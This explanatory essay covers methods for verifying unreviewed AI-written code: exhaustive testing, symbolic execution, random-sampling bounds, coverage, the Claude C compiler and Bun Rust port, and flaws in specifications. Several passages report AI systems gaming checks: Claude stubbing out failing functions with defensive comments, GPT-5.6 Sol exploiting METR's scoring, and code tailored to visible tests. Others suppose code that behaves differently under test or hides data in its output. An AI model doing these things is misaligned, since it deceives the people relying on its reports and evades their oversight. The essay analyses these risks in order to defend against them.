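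Changing the number format can also invalidate a guarantee. The library CR-LIBM rounds 64-bit results correctly, but *RLIBM-32* reports that some of them are wrong after a program rounds them again to 32 bits. Rounding twice can cause the same error in decimals. Rounding 3.46 to one decimal place gives 3.5, and rounding that to a whole number gives 4, although the whole number nearest to 3.46 is 3. Gladman and colleagues note that the same compiled program may also give different results on Intel and AMD chips, because the two companies implement certain approximate instructions differently.

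Gladman and colleagues could not test every pair of inputs for functions that take two. The function that raises x to the power y, for example, has about 2^61 pairs of positive 32-bit inputs with results in range. For two-input functions and all 64-bit functions, they searched for inputs that produce large errors. Their program divided the inputs into ranges, tried about a million random values in each, and then subdivided the ranges with the largest errors. This finds errors much faster than blind sampling, but the largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

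### Covering many cases with one check

Dijkstra concluded from his multiplier example that testers had to look inside the mechanism. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he explained that a program's structure can justify the claim that if certain cases work, all the others must too. Several techniques now automate this kind of reasoning.

*Symbolic execution* runs a program on a symbol that stands for any input. The following code charges a fee of 2%, with a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 5,000:

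```
fee := amount / 50
if fee < 20:
    fee := 20
if fee > 5000:
    fee := 5000
```

A symbolic execution tool calls the amount A and follows both outcomes of each `if`, recording what must be true of A to get there. It finds three possible paths:

- If A is below 1,000, the fee is 20.
- If A is between 1,000 and 250,049, the fee is A/50, rounded down.
- If A is 250,050 or more, the fee is 5,000.

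A fourth path would require a fee that has just been raised to 20 to exceed 5,000, which is impossible, so the tool discards it. For each of the three remaining paths, an SMT solver checks that the fee lies between 20 and 5,000. Together, these checks prove that the fee stays within those limits for all 2.1 billion non-negative 32-bit amounts.

The difficulty is the number of paths. A program with 30 independent `if` statements can have more than a billion, and every pass through a loop may add more. Tools often have to stop before they have followed them all. A partial run is still useful for finding bugs, but it doesn't show whether the remaining paths are correct.

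*Bounded model checking*, the technique behind Kani, avoids listing the paths. It combines them into a single formula, with a new variable for each value that the fee takes:

```
fee0 = amount / 50
fee1 = (20 if fee0 < 20, otherwise fee0)
fee2 = (5000 if fee1 > 5000, otherwise fee1)
fee2 < 20 or fee2 > 5000
```

The last line states that the result is wrong, so if no amount makes all four lines true, the code is correct for every amount. Thirty `if` statements would add only about thirty lines to the formula. But a solver may take impractically long to search even a fairly short formula, as happened with the greatest common divisor function from Firecracker.

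If the code has loops, the result is a proof only if the limit on passes is high enough. A limit of ten would miss a fault in the eleventh pass, so Kani also checks that the loop has finished. No limit is high enough for a server that runs until someone switches it off, so its author needs a loop invariant.

Symmetry reduces the work when many cases are copies of one another. For example, doubling a number halves its reciprocal and leaves the significant digits unchanged, as long as the result stays within the format's range, so numbers between 1 and 2 can stand for the rest. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) describes such a test for code that corrects slightly inaccurate results. It covers every 32-bit value between 1 and 2 with each of eight possible errors, about 67 million cases in total.

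The symmetry has to be in the code as well as in the mathematics. The sine of −x is always minus the sine of x, but a program may handle negative numbers in a separate branch with a bug of its own. Before skipping the negative numbers, a tester has to prove that the code treats both signs alike. Similarly, if each of three threads touches shared data in just one of its ten steps, only six orders can affect the result, instead of 5.5 trillion. But the tool must first establish that the other 27 steps don't touch shared data.

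Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann, in *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, combined exhaustive search with proof to handle 64-bit numbers. Rather than test a library on every input, they looked for the inputs whose exact sine lies extremely close to a point where rounding changes from one number to the next. A library is most likely to get these cases wrong. Once the closest case is known, a library's author can guarantee correct rounding for all inputs just by proving that the code's error is smaller than that case's distance from the rounding point.

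Checking each input separately with GNU MPFR would have taken far too long. The researchers arranged the inputs into series in which the sine changes very gradually, so they could get each approximate value from the previous one with a few additions. They then calculated precisely only the sines whose approximate values fell near a rounding point. A theorem bounding the approximation error guarantees that this procedure misses no hard case.

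Searching 2^52 inputs took less than four hours on one 256-core machine, and sixteen such machines could cover the whole sine function in under two weeks. An earlier estimate for the same job was about 6,000 years on a single core. The search also found a hard case for the tangent that an earlier, more elaborate method had missed. A search can now cover every 64-bit number for a calculation this simple, but the method relies on special properties of the sine that most software lacks.

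### What a random sample can show

When none of these methods works, a tester can still draw inputs at random and estimate how often the program fails. Suppose it fails on each input with an unknown probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all n tests pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This bound is one in a thousand after 3,000 tests without a failure, and one in a million after three million.

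The calculation assumes that the test inputs follow the same pattern as those in real use and that the oracle detects every failure. It also assumes that nobody has changed the program since the tests began, because even a small edit could introduce a new fault. Finally, it assumes that the program's author did not tailor the code to the particular tests, as AI agents sometimes do when they can read them.

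For most business software, a bound of one in a million would be excellent, and millions of automatic tests cost little. Software that people's lives depend on has to meet a much higher standard, commonly no more than 10^-9 failures an hour. To show that, the 3/n rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked through an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails once in 10^10 hours on average, so testers would expect to wait 1,141,550 years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

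Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the way a program improves as people fix its bugs. In one experiment, the probability of failure fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

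Their conclusion depends on how often the system receives an input. They calculated that if it receives one a day and each test case takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 1.3 years. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

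A program with a very low failure rate can still have a rare trigger, a single input that makes it fail. Suppose a program accepts any 64-bit number and gives a wrong answer for exactly one. A trillion random tests have about a 5 × 10^-8 chance of finding it. If they all pass, the tester can correctly report a failure rate below three in a trillion, even though the program still fails on that input.

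Lefèvre and colleagues tried the hard cases they had identified on two copies of MathLib, a library said to round correctly to the nearest number. One copy passed, but the other gave the wrong sine for two inputs, about 0.2521 and its negative. If those are its only wrong sines, random testing at a billion inputs a second would take about 290 years on average to find one of them.

A rare trigger matters a great deal if an attacker chooses the inputs, but hardly at all if inputs arrive at random and the damage is small. The Heartbleed bug, for example, would almost never have appeared in samples of ordinary traffic, but an attacker could trigger it by deliberately misstating a length.

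### Code coverage

Programmers often report that their tests have "100% coverage". This refers to the code that the tests have run, whereas the coverage condition in the argument for replacing review concerns the cases they have checked. There are three common measures:

- **Line coverage** is the share of lines that at least one test runs.
- **Branch coverage** is the share of outcomes that the tests produce at the program's decisions. Full coverage means that every `if` has come out both true and false.
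- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)** applies to decisions made up of several conditions. For each condition, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the outcome. DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, requires MC/DC for the most critical programs.

Suppose an electronic door should open for anyone with a badge during the day, and for everyone in a fire. A programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place:

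```
open := false
if badge and (daytime or fire):
    open := true
```

There are only eight cases. The last column of the table shows the smallest sets of tests that reach full coverage by each measure.

| Badge | Daytime | Fire | Door should | Door does | Tests that include this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | open | open | line, branch, MC/DC |
| no | yes | no | stay shut | stay shut | branch, MC/DC |
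| yes | no | no | stay shut | stay shut | MC/DC |
| yes | no | yes | open | open | MC/DC |
| yes | yes | yes | open | open | exhaustive only |
| no | no | no | stay shut | stay shut | exhaustive only |
| no | yes | yes | open | **stay shut** | exhaustive only |
| no | no | yes | open | **stay shut** | exhaustive only |

One test is enough for full line coverage, two for branch coverage and four for MC/DC, and the faulty code passes all of them. Only the complete set of eight tests reveals that the door traps people without badges in a fire. A different choice of four tests might have caught the mistake, but MC/DC doesn't require that choice. The gap between MC/DC and exhaustive testing grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with 20 conditions has about a million cases, but 21 tests can be enough for full MC/DC.

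Code coverage is more useful for finding code that no test has run. If a program contains a special instruction for one 64-bit number, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a coverage report will list the line as never run, and someone can ask what it is for. The report would not reveal the midpoint overflow, because ordinary lists also run the faulty line and get the right answer.

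## Unread code released on the strength of partial tests

Most programs have too many possible cases for a computer to try them all, and few developers write proofs. People who stop reading AI-written code therefore mostly rely on tests that check a small part of what the program may encounter. In 2026, people relied on such tests for a beginner's exercise, a C compiler and a program with 22 million downloads a month.

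### Lavigne's experiment

Peter Lavigne, a programmer, ran an experiment to find out what it would take for him to use AI-generated code in production without reviewing it. In a passage reprinted in Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026), he defines reviewing as reading code line by line, and verifying as confirming that it is correct, whether by reading it, through machine-enforceable constraints, or both. After the experiment, he no longer thought he must always review AI-generated code, only that he must always verify it.

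The AI's task was FizzBuzz, an exercise in which a program replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". According to *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026), the AI had to meet constraints of three kinds:

- **Property-based tests** check a general rule on many random inputs. One rule was that every positive multiple of 15 gives "FizzBuzz".
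- **Mutation testing** makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as swapping an operator, and requires at least one test to fail each time.
- **A ban on side effects** stops the code from writing files, using the network or changing anything else outside itself.

Mutation testing also exposes code that does more than its tests require. In an example from *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code*, a function that doubles a number also prints a debugging message. When the tool blanks out the message, every test still passes, so no test requires it.

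Lavigne admitted that setting up these constraints took more work than reading the code would have, though he expects better tools to reduce the overhead. FizzBuzz is also too simple to show how useful the constraints are. It takes one number, keeps no state and can be specified in one sentence, so a computer could test it on every 32-bit number in minutes.

### What the main methods can find

A University of Cambridge lecture rates unit tests and fuzzing as highly reliable, but only "for tested paths". The paths a tool tests depend on how it generates test cases.

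With Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, the developer names a type of input, such as integers, and the library runs the test with random values of that type, such as 0, −18,588 and 32,616. Testing the midpoint calculation this way would have exposed the fault almost at once, because the sum of two random non-negative 32-bit integers overflows about half the time, and the rule lo ≤ m ≤ hi then fails. But a property-based test of the whole binary search would almost certainly have missed the fault, because the library would have generated lists of perhaps a hundred elements rather than a billion.

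Some testing libraries do better than choosing inputs purely at random. Antithesis (2026), a company that sells testing tools, mentions searching the program's code for constants to use as inputs, so that if the code treats one particular number differently, the tool tries that number. When every test passes, the evidence is statistical and concerns only the stated rule and the kinds of input the tool generates.

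*Fuzzing* means feeding a program malformed input and watching for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps each input that reaches new code and makes variations of it, so it gradually gets past checks that random data would fail. It can run for months because nobody has to supply the expected outputs, but for the same reason it misses wrong outputs that don't cause a crash. A fuzzer that altered the length field could have triggered Heartbleed, but it would have missed the bug because the server would have sent a normal-looking reply. Testers therefore combine fuzzing with a *sanitizer*, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. A clean run shows that no input so far has caused a crash or an error that the sanitizer detects.

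Mutation testing generates faulty versions of a program instead of inputs. Its score is the share of these *mutants* that fail at least one test, so it measures how good the tests are and gives little direct information about the code. robbyb910 reports in *The Verification Gap* that showing an AI the mutants that passed every test raised the score from around 70% to 78% on the next attempt. The method is slow on large programs because the tool may have to rerun the tests for every mutant.

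Tests can get a perfect score and still miss a mistake, as the four MC/DC tests for the faulty fire door do. If a tool swaps either operator or deletes any of the three conditions, at least one test fails, so a typical tool would give these tests a perfect score. But moving the brackets to where they belong changes none of the four results, so the tests can't show whether the door traps people or lets them out.

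*Deterministic simulation* is for testing systems whose faults depend on timing. For example, if a shop's server records a payment but the network loses the reply, the customer's device may try again and the server may charge the customer twice. An ordinary test would hardly ever lose the reply at that moment. A simulator runs the whole system while controlling the clock, the network, the disks and the order in which threads run. It derives every random choice from one starting number, the *seed*, so developers can replay any failure exactly. They can try millions of seeds, but each one covers a single sequence of events, and the simulator produces only the kinds of failure that someone built into it.

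### A C compiler checked against GCC

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. Each copy worked in an endless loop of choosing and completing tasks, with no internet access and no person directing it.

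Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He warned that the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. He collected existing test suites for compilers and wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs. Late in the project the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

The hardest target was Linux. Every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini solved this by using GCC, the standard free C compiler, as a test oracle:

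1. A script compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting system worked, the script looked for the fault elsewhere.
3. If the system failed, the script compiled some of the selected files with GCC instead, to narrow down the cause.

Different agents could now work on different files. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled a particular pair of files, so finding them required a further search for such pairs. The oracle showed only whether the complete system worked, so a wrongly compiled file might go undetected if it did no visible harm during the test.

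The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor, along with programs such as SQLite and PostgreSQL, and it passes about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini lists its failures too:

- It can't build every project and is not yet a replacement for a real compiler.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. The demonstration used GCC's.
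- Its code runs less efficiently than GCC's does with all optimisation switched off.
- It calls GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Its own version came to more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and repairs kept breaking old ones.

Carlini calls the quality of the Rust code reasonable but doesn't say how much of it he read. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code after publication. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) describes him as generally impressed. Carlini was less comfortable. He used to break into companies' products for a living, to find their weaknesses, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. He warns that people who watch a program pass its tests too readily conclude that it is finished,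 which he says is seldom true.

In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura makes the more specific accusation that the compiler "hard-codes values to satisfy the test suite" and will not generalise, but he doesn't identify the values or the tests. Carlini mentions no hard-coded values in his account, although he does admit to the call to GCC, which he describes as cheating.

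The compiler's success with large programs counts against de Moura's broader claim, since stored answers to small tests could not compile a database. However, the agents had used some of those programs, including SQLite and Redis, as targets while they worked, so success with them is weaker evidence of how the compiler handles programs the agents had never seen. The hard-coding charge is therefore unconfirmed, but the compiler plausibly handles its test material better than C programs in general.

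### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. His team kept fixing code that released memory too early, twice or never, even though they ran a sanitizer on every change and fuzzed Bun around the clock. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors before a program can run, so in May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust.

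The translation took 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust and at least two others looked for errors. These reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the change was wrong. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. The last step was to run Bun's existing tests, which were written in TypeScript and so could run on either version. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the port after the tests had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that they were really running.

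The port added just over a million lines, or about 92,000 a day, far more than one person can read. Sumner read the translation guide, watched the agents' output and compared "a lot of the code" with the original, but he doesn't say what share. For the rest, he checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a complaint that the Bun team had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner said the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out altering them.

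By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. Sumner describes four of them:

| Task | Zig version | Rust version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a file to the list that Bun reloads after a change | Does it in every build | Omits it from the release build | Reloading fails in some React projects |
| Reading 16-bit text with an odd number of bytes | Ignores the last byte | Stops the program | Crash |
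| Storing long file names | Has room for 8.4 million | Has room for 270,272, because the port kept a placeholder value | Real projects hit the limit |
| Colouring printed messages | Converts colour markers before inserting names | Converts them afterwards | A stray letter after package names |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) had explained why translation is prone to this. If the original program's behaviour in an edge case depends on the compiler, nobody can translate it exactly without knowing what its author expected to happen there.

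*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes another problem, which a developer reported within days of the merge. One function in Bun allowed ordinary code to keep a reference to memory that might no longer be valid. Rust guarantees memory safety only if the code in `unsafe` blocks, which the compiler does not fully check, is correct. In July, these blocks contained about 4% of Bun's Rust code, or roughly 27,000 lines.

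The port also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. After building the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version 609. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, found in its own tests that a memory leak was gone and that its database connections now recovered after a pause instead of locking up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" the switch. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of Rust files inside the installed program.

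On this evidence, the port is probably more reliable than the program it replaced, at least in how it handles memory. But Sumner supplied the counts of new and repaired faults, and published them six weeks before the first stable release, which *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced on August 20. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes an October 10 update that fixed 166 issues, though some of these may predate the port or come from new features.

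Fuzzing has found more faults since the merge. By July the team's fuzzers had run Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times, leading to about 15 repairs. People review these repairs, but the volume of other changes makes thorough reading hard. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted more than 5,000 open pull requests, and 15,800 changes from Bun's automated account in one month, compared with 790 from Sumner.

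The compiler and the port both reproduced something that already existed, so the agents could learn the right behaviour from GCC, the old Bun and thousands of existing tests. Most new software has no such reference, and the company building it has to work out the right behaviour for itself.

### When the author optimises for the tests

During the port, Sumner asked Claude to make every part of Bun compile. Claude replaced functions that contained errors with *stubs*, which compile but do none of the work. Because Sumner was reading the agents' output, he noticed this and the suspiciously long comments that defended such workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and reports that the behaviour stopped within hours.

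Tests are good evidence when the author wrote the code without regard to them, because an error anywhere then has some chance of making a test fail. If the author can see the tests, code can pass them and be useless for everything else. Suppose the tests for FizzBuzz try only 3, 5 and 15:

```
if n == 3: return "Fizz"
if n == 5: return "Buzz"
if n == 15: return "FizzBuzz"
```

This code passes every test, and the tests run every line. It also gets a perfect mutation score, because changing any of the numbers or words makes a test fail. Mutation testing finds code that the tests don't constrain, but here the tests constrain all of it. A property-based test would expose the trick as soon as it tried the input 30.

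Repeated attempts can get a wrong program past partial tests even if the AI that wrote it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose that each wrong version has a 1% chance of passing. If the AI submits 100 different wrong versions, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. AI agents work this way, revising their code until the tests pass.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which the model fails half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on whether runs in which the model cheated by exploiting the scoring count as successes or failures. METR does not consider the figures robust.

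Tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems in which an AI must repair a project and pass its tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The audited problems were not a random sample, but even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

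OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. When a test rejects correct solutions, a model has to match some detail that the test's author happened to choose, which it may remember from training. A pass is then a sign that the model already knew the answer, and a correct solution written without that knowledge fails.

### Hidden tests, fresh inputs and separate authors

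Developers can take away many of these opportunities by keeping the tests where the AI can't read or edit them, so it can't copy the answers into its code. But an AI that learns after each attempt whether it passed still gains some information about the tests, so a fixed set of hidden tests gets weaker with use.

Fresh random inputs don't lose their value in this way. By the 3/n rule, a program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. If an AI submits 20 such programs, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers can bring that risk back to 5% by running about 6,000 new tests on each submission. A million submissions would need only about 17,000 tests each, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. For most functions, the extra tests take little computing time.

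The difficulty in testing is knowing the correct output for each input. Developers of a C compiler can test it on an unlimited number of new programs by comparing the results with GCC's. Developers of a new pricing system have no such reference, so they must write general rules, for example that a discount never raises the price. Random inputs will then reveal only violations of those rules.

It helps to have someone else write the tests, because an author who misunderstands the requirements tends to make the same mistake in both the code and its tests. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?*, from the maker of an AI programming tool, describes deriving property-based tests from the written requirements instead of the code. Telling an AI to write the tests before the code is less reliable. The developer who wrote *Improving AI-generated tests using mutation testing* gave that instruction,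 and the AI systems did not follow it.

Having someone other than the code's author write the tests does not guarantee that they will catch what the author missed. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that tests give no protection if the developer and the AI both forget the same edge case, such as an empty list. Two AI models may well share more of these gaps than two people with different experience. Bun's tests were written before the Rust code they checked, so they were about as independent of it as tests can be, but they still missed the 19 regressions.

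Together, these measures can make tests nearly as informative about an AI's code as about the code of a programmer who never saw the tests. That is a large improvement, and it may well be enough for an internal tool or a website. But random tests still miss faults that only rare inputs trigger, and a hostile author can plant such a fault.

A program may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Bun's reloading fault was an accidental example, since the development build worked and only the release build omitted the step. An AI could produce the same effect by writing code that checks for a file found only on the test machine, and neither hidden tests nor fresh inputs would reveal it. Developers can make this harder by testing the exact program that users will receive, on machines set up like the users' own.

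## Whether the specification says what people want

Suppose a team wants a function that sorts a list, and its specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. A proof that the program meets the specification would be valid, and a better proof checker would not help, because the mistake is in the specification.

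### Sorting and compression

The specification must also require that each value occur the same number of times in the output as in the input. If it requires only that every value in one list occur somewhere in the other, a program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. For a list of whole numbers, the full specification allows only one output, since there is only one way to put the given numbers in increasing order.

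Very different programs can produce that output. One tries arrangements of the list until it finds one that is in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. Another program sorts quickly but also sends a copy of the list to a stranger's server. Both meet the specification, because it only relates outputs to inputs and doesn't restrict running time or network use.

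Compression is a harder case. The natural theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, or decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x. The authors of lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, proved a theorem of this form. But the theorem also holds if both functions simply return their input unchanged. Excluding this do-nothing compressor, and others nearly as useless, takes further theorems:

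- **Format.** The compressor always produces a valid file in a published format such as gzip, and the decompressor correctly decodes every valid file in that format. This excludes plain copying, since most files are not valid gzip files. However, gzip allows a compressor to store data uncompressed behind a short header, so a program that only adds headers would still pass.
- **Size.** It is tempting to require that the output always be shorter than the input, but no program can achieve this. There are 2^n files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter files, so two files would have to share one compressed version, and the decompressor could not tell which to return. A more realistic theorem is that the output is never longer than that of a simple reference compressor, such as one that replaces each run of a repeated byte with the byte and a count.
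- **Bad input.** The decompressor rejects every invalid file with an error and never uses more than a stated amount of memory. The original theorem covers only files that came from the compressor, but an attacker can send any file.

Each of these theorems rules out bad programs that somebody thought of, and nothing guarantees that somebody thought of them all. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains why. It treats the user's intention as a set of acceptable results, and a specification as correct if it allows exactly those results. A computer can often compare two formulas, but it can't compare a formula with the user's intention, because only the user knows what that is.

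### Four kinds of failure

Specifications fail in four main ways:

- A **vacuous** specification constrains nothing. Its postcondition may be true of every result, or its precondition may exclude every input.
- An **incomplete** specification leaves out part of the required result, as when a sorting function may drop elements.
- A **wrong** specification requires something people don't want. Amster and colleagues give the example of a function that should remove the first element of a list, with a specification that describes removing the last.
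- A **silent** specification may describe the result perfectly but omit time, memory, secrecy and side effects.

Errors in preconditions and postconditions have different effects. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a function that finds the first position of a value in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the value is not there. They give four faulty specifications:

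| Mistake | Example | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Input must be strictly increasing | Excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Code that fails on repeated values can pass |
| Input need not be sorted | Includes 3, 2, 3 | Correct binary search fails |
| Output may not be −1 | No acceptable answer when searching for a missing 24 | Correct code fails |
| Output may be any position with the right value | Accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 | Wrong code can pass |

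The two mistakes that make correct code fail verification are a nuisance, but people discover them because they have to find out why the proof fails. The other two are more dangerous because the proof succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look further.

Researchers use the terms *soundness* and *completeness* in opposite ways when describing specifications. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts no wrong behaviour, while Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls it sound if it rejects no correct behaviour. It is clearer to call a specification too weak if it lets wrong code pass and too strong if it makes correct code fail.

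### When the author is hostile

A human reviewer checks code against unwritten expectations as well as written ones. Anyone reading a sorting function that opens a network connection would ask why it does so. A proof checker compares the code only with the specification, so a team that replaces human review with a proof loses the check on its unwritten expectations.

This loss is tolerable if the author is honest, because honest programmers have no reason to send the list anywhere and users soon notice very slow code. But a hostile author can search for harmful behaviour that the specification permits. What the specification omits therefore matters more than the other failures here, because even a perfect description of the result leaves such an author free to do anything else.

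A hostile author can also exploit small freedoms that the specification leaves in the result. Suppose a function sorts customer records by date, and the specification allows records with the same date to come out in any order. Twenty records with the same date have 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so their order can encode a 61-bit number. Three such lists could carry a 128-bit encryption key to anyone who sees the output. Adding a clause that requires records with the same date to keep their original order prevents this.

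*Non-interference* is a general way to specify secrecy. The specification divides the inputs and outputs into secret and public ones, and requires that the public outputs depend only on the public inputs. In symbols, f(p, s) = f(p, t) for all p, s and t, where f(p, s) is the public output for public input p and secret s. Heartbleed violated this property, because the server's reply to one user depended on what other users had left in its memory. An ordinary Hoare triple describes a single run, whereas non-interference compares two, so a tool has to reason about two copies of the program side by side.

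The definition also covers running time if the author counts it as a public output. Suppose a program compares a password with a guess letter by letter and stops at the first difference. An attacker who measures the running time learns how many letters were right, and can find an eight-letter password in at most 208 guesses instead of 209 billion. A program that always compares all eight letters does not have this flaw.

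Full non-interference is too strict for many programs. A password checker has to reveal whether the guess was right, and a payroll system may have to publish the average salary of each department. The specification must list such exceptions, and a hostile author could exploit any of them. For instance, the average salary of a department with one employee reveals that person's salary.

Limits on permitted effects complement secrecy rules by forbidding any effect the specification doesn't explicitly allow. An ordinary Lean function from lists to lists can't open a file or use the network, because a function that does so has a different type. Dafny requires each method to list the existing objects it may change. The safety policy in Necula's proof-carrying code restricted which memory a program could read, regardless of the program's purpose. An operating system can also enforce a limit without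 any proof, by running the program without network access.

People then need to read only the list of permitted effects. If a sorting function has no side effects and the specification determines its output exactly, a hostile author can exploit only physical effects such as running time, memory use and power consumption. The proof that a loop ends helps limit running time, because it uses a number that shrinks on each pass, and that number also limits the number of passes. Turning that limit into seconds requires assumptions about the hardware.

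The gap stays wide for programs that need many effects. An email program, for example, needs access to both the network and private messages. A hostile author could write it to hide private data in the wording or timing of the emails it is supposed to send, and a specification strict enough to prevent this would have to determine nearly everything the program does.

### Ways to check a specification

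Since no computer can compare a specification with an intention directly, every way of checking one yields evidence rather than proof.

Having an expert read the specification comes closest to comparing it directly with what people want, because the expert may know what they intended. But experts miss errors in specifications, as they do in code. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong but an automatic check found to be incomplete.

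*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for AI systems consisting of 161 small programming problems with specifications that people wrote in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three AI systems to audit the specifications and found that 80 were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

Most of the errors were small slips in notation. In 48 of the 80, the author had fallen into a known Lean pitfall. In 15 specifications, "and" appeared where "if ... then" was needed. For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" becomes "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. Another 12 had a precedence error, like the misplaced brackets in the fire door code. In 21 cases the author had misinterpreted the English description.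 A reader who already knows what the function should do can easily overlook such slips.

Trying to prove code correct against the flawed specifications exposed only about half of them. For many of the others, the AI systems wrote an implementation and a valid proof that it met the flawed specification. One system did this 34 times, another 33 times and the third 24 times.

People can also run a simple reference program, like the slow Fibonacci function, to see what it does. Thakur and colleagues avoided such specifications because an AI could copy the answer from them. This makes sense for a test of AI systems, but in a real project the only harm from copying would be a slow program. The drawback is that a reference program also settles choices that users don't care about. If two routes are equally short, it returns one of them, and a new program that returns the other fails the proof.

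**Known examples** are most useful if they include wrong results. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give the example of removing the element at position 2 from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, where positions count from 0. The correct result is 1, 2, 4, 5. Their specification has three clauses, and each of the following wrong results violates exactly one:

- 1, 2, 4 is too short.
- 2, 2, 4, 5 changes an element before the gap.
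- 1, 2, 4, 4 changes an element after it.

If the author had forgotten a clause, the specification would have accepted one of these. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much such examples matter, using problems from Codeforces, a programming competition in which participants try to break one another's solutions with awkward inputs. Of the specifications written by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 77% passed when tested only on valid inputs and correct outputs, and 58% passed after the researchers added invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust, are logical formulas that normally can't run, so to test them the researchers extended a Verus feature that turns them into executable code.

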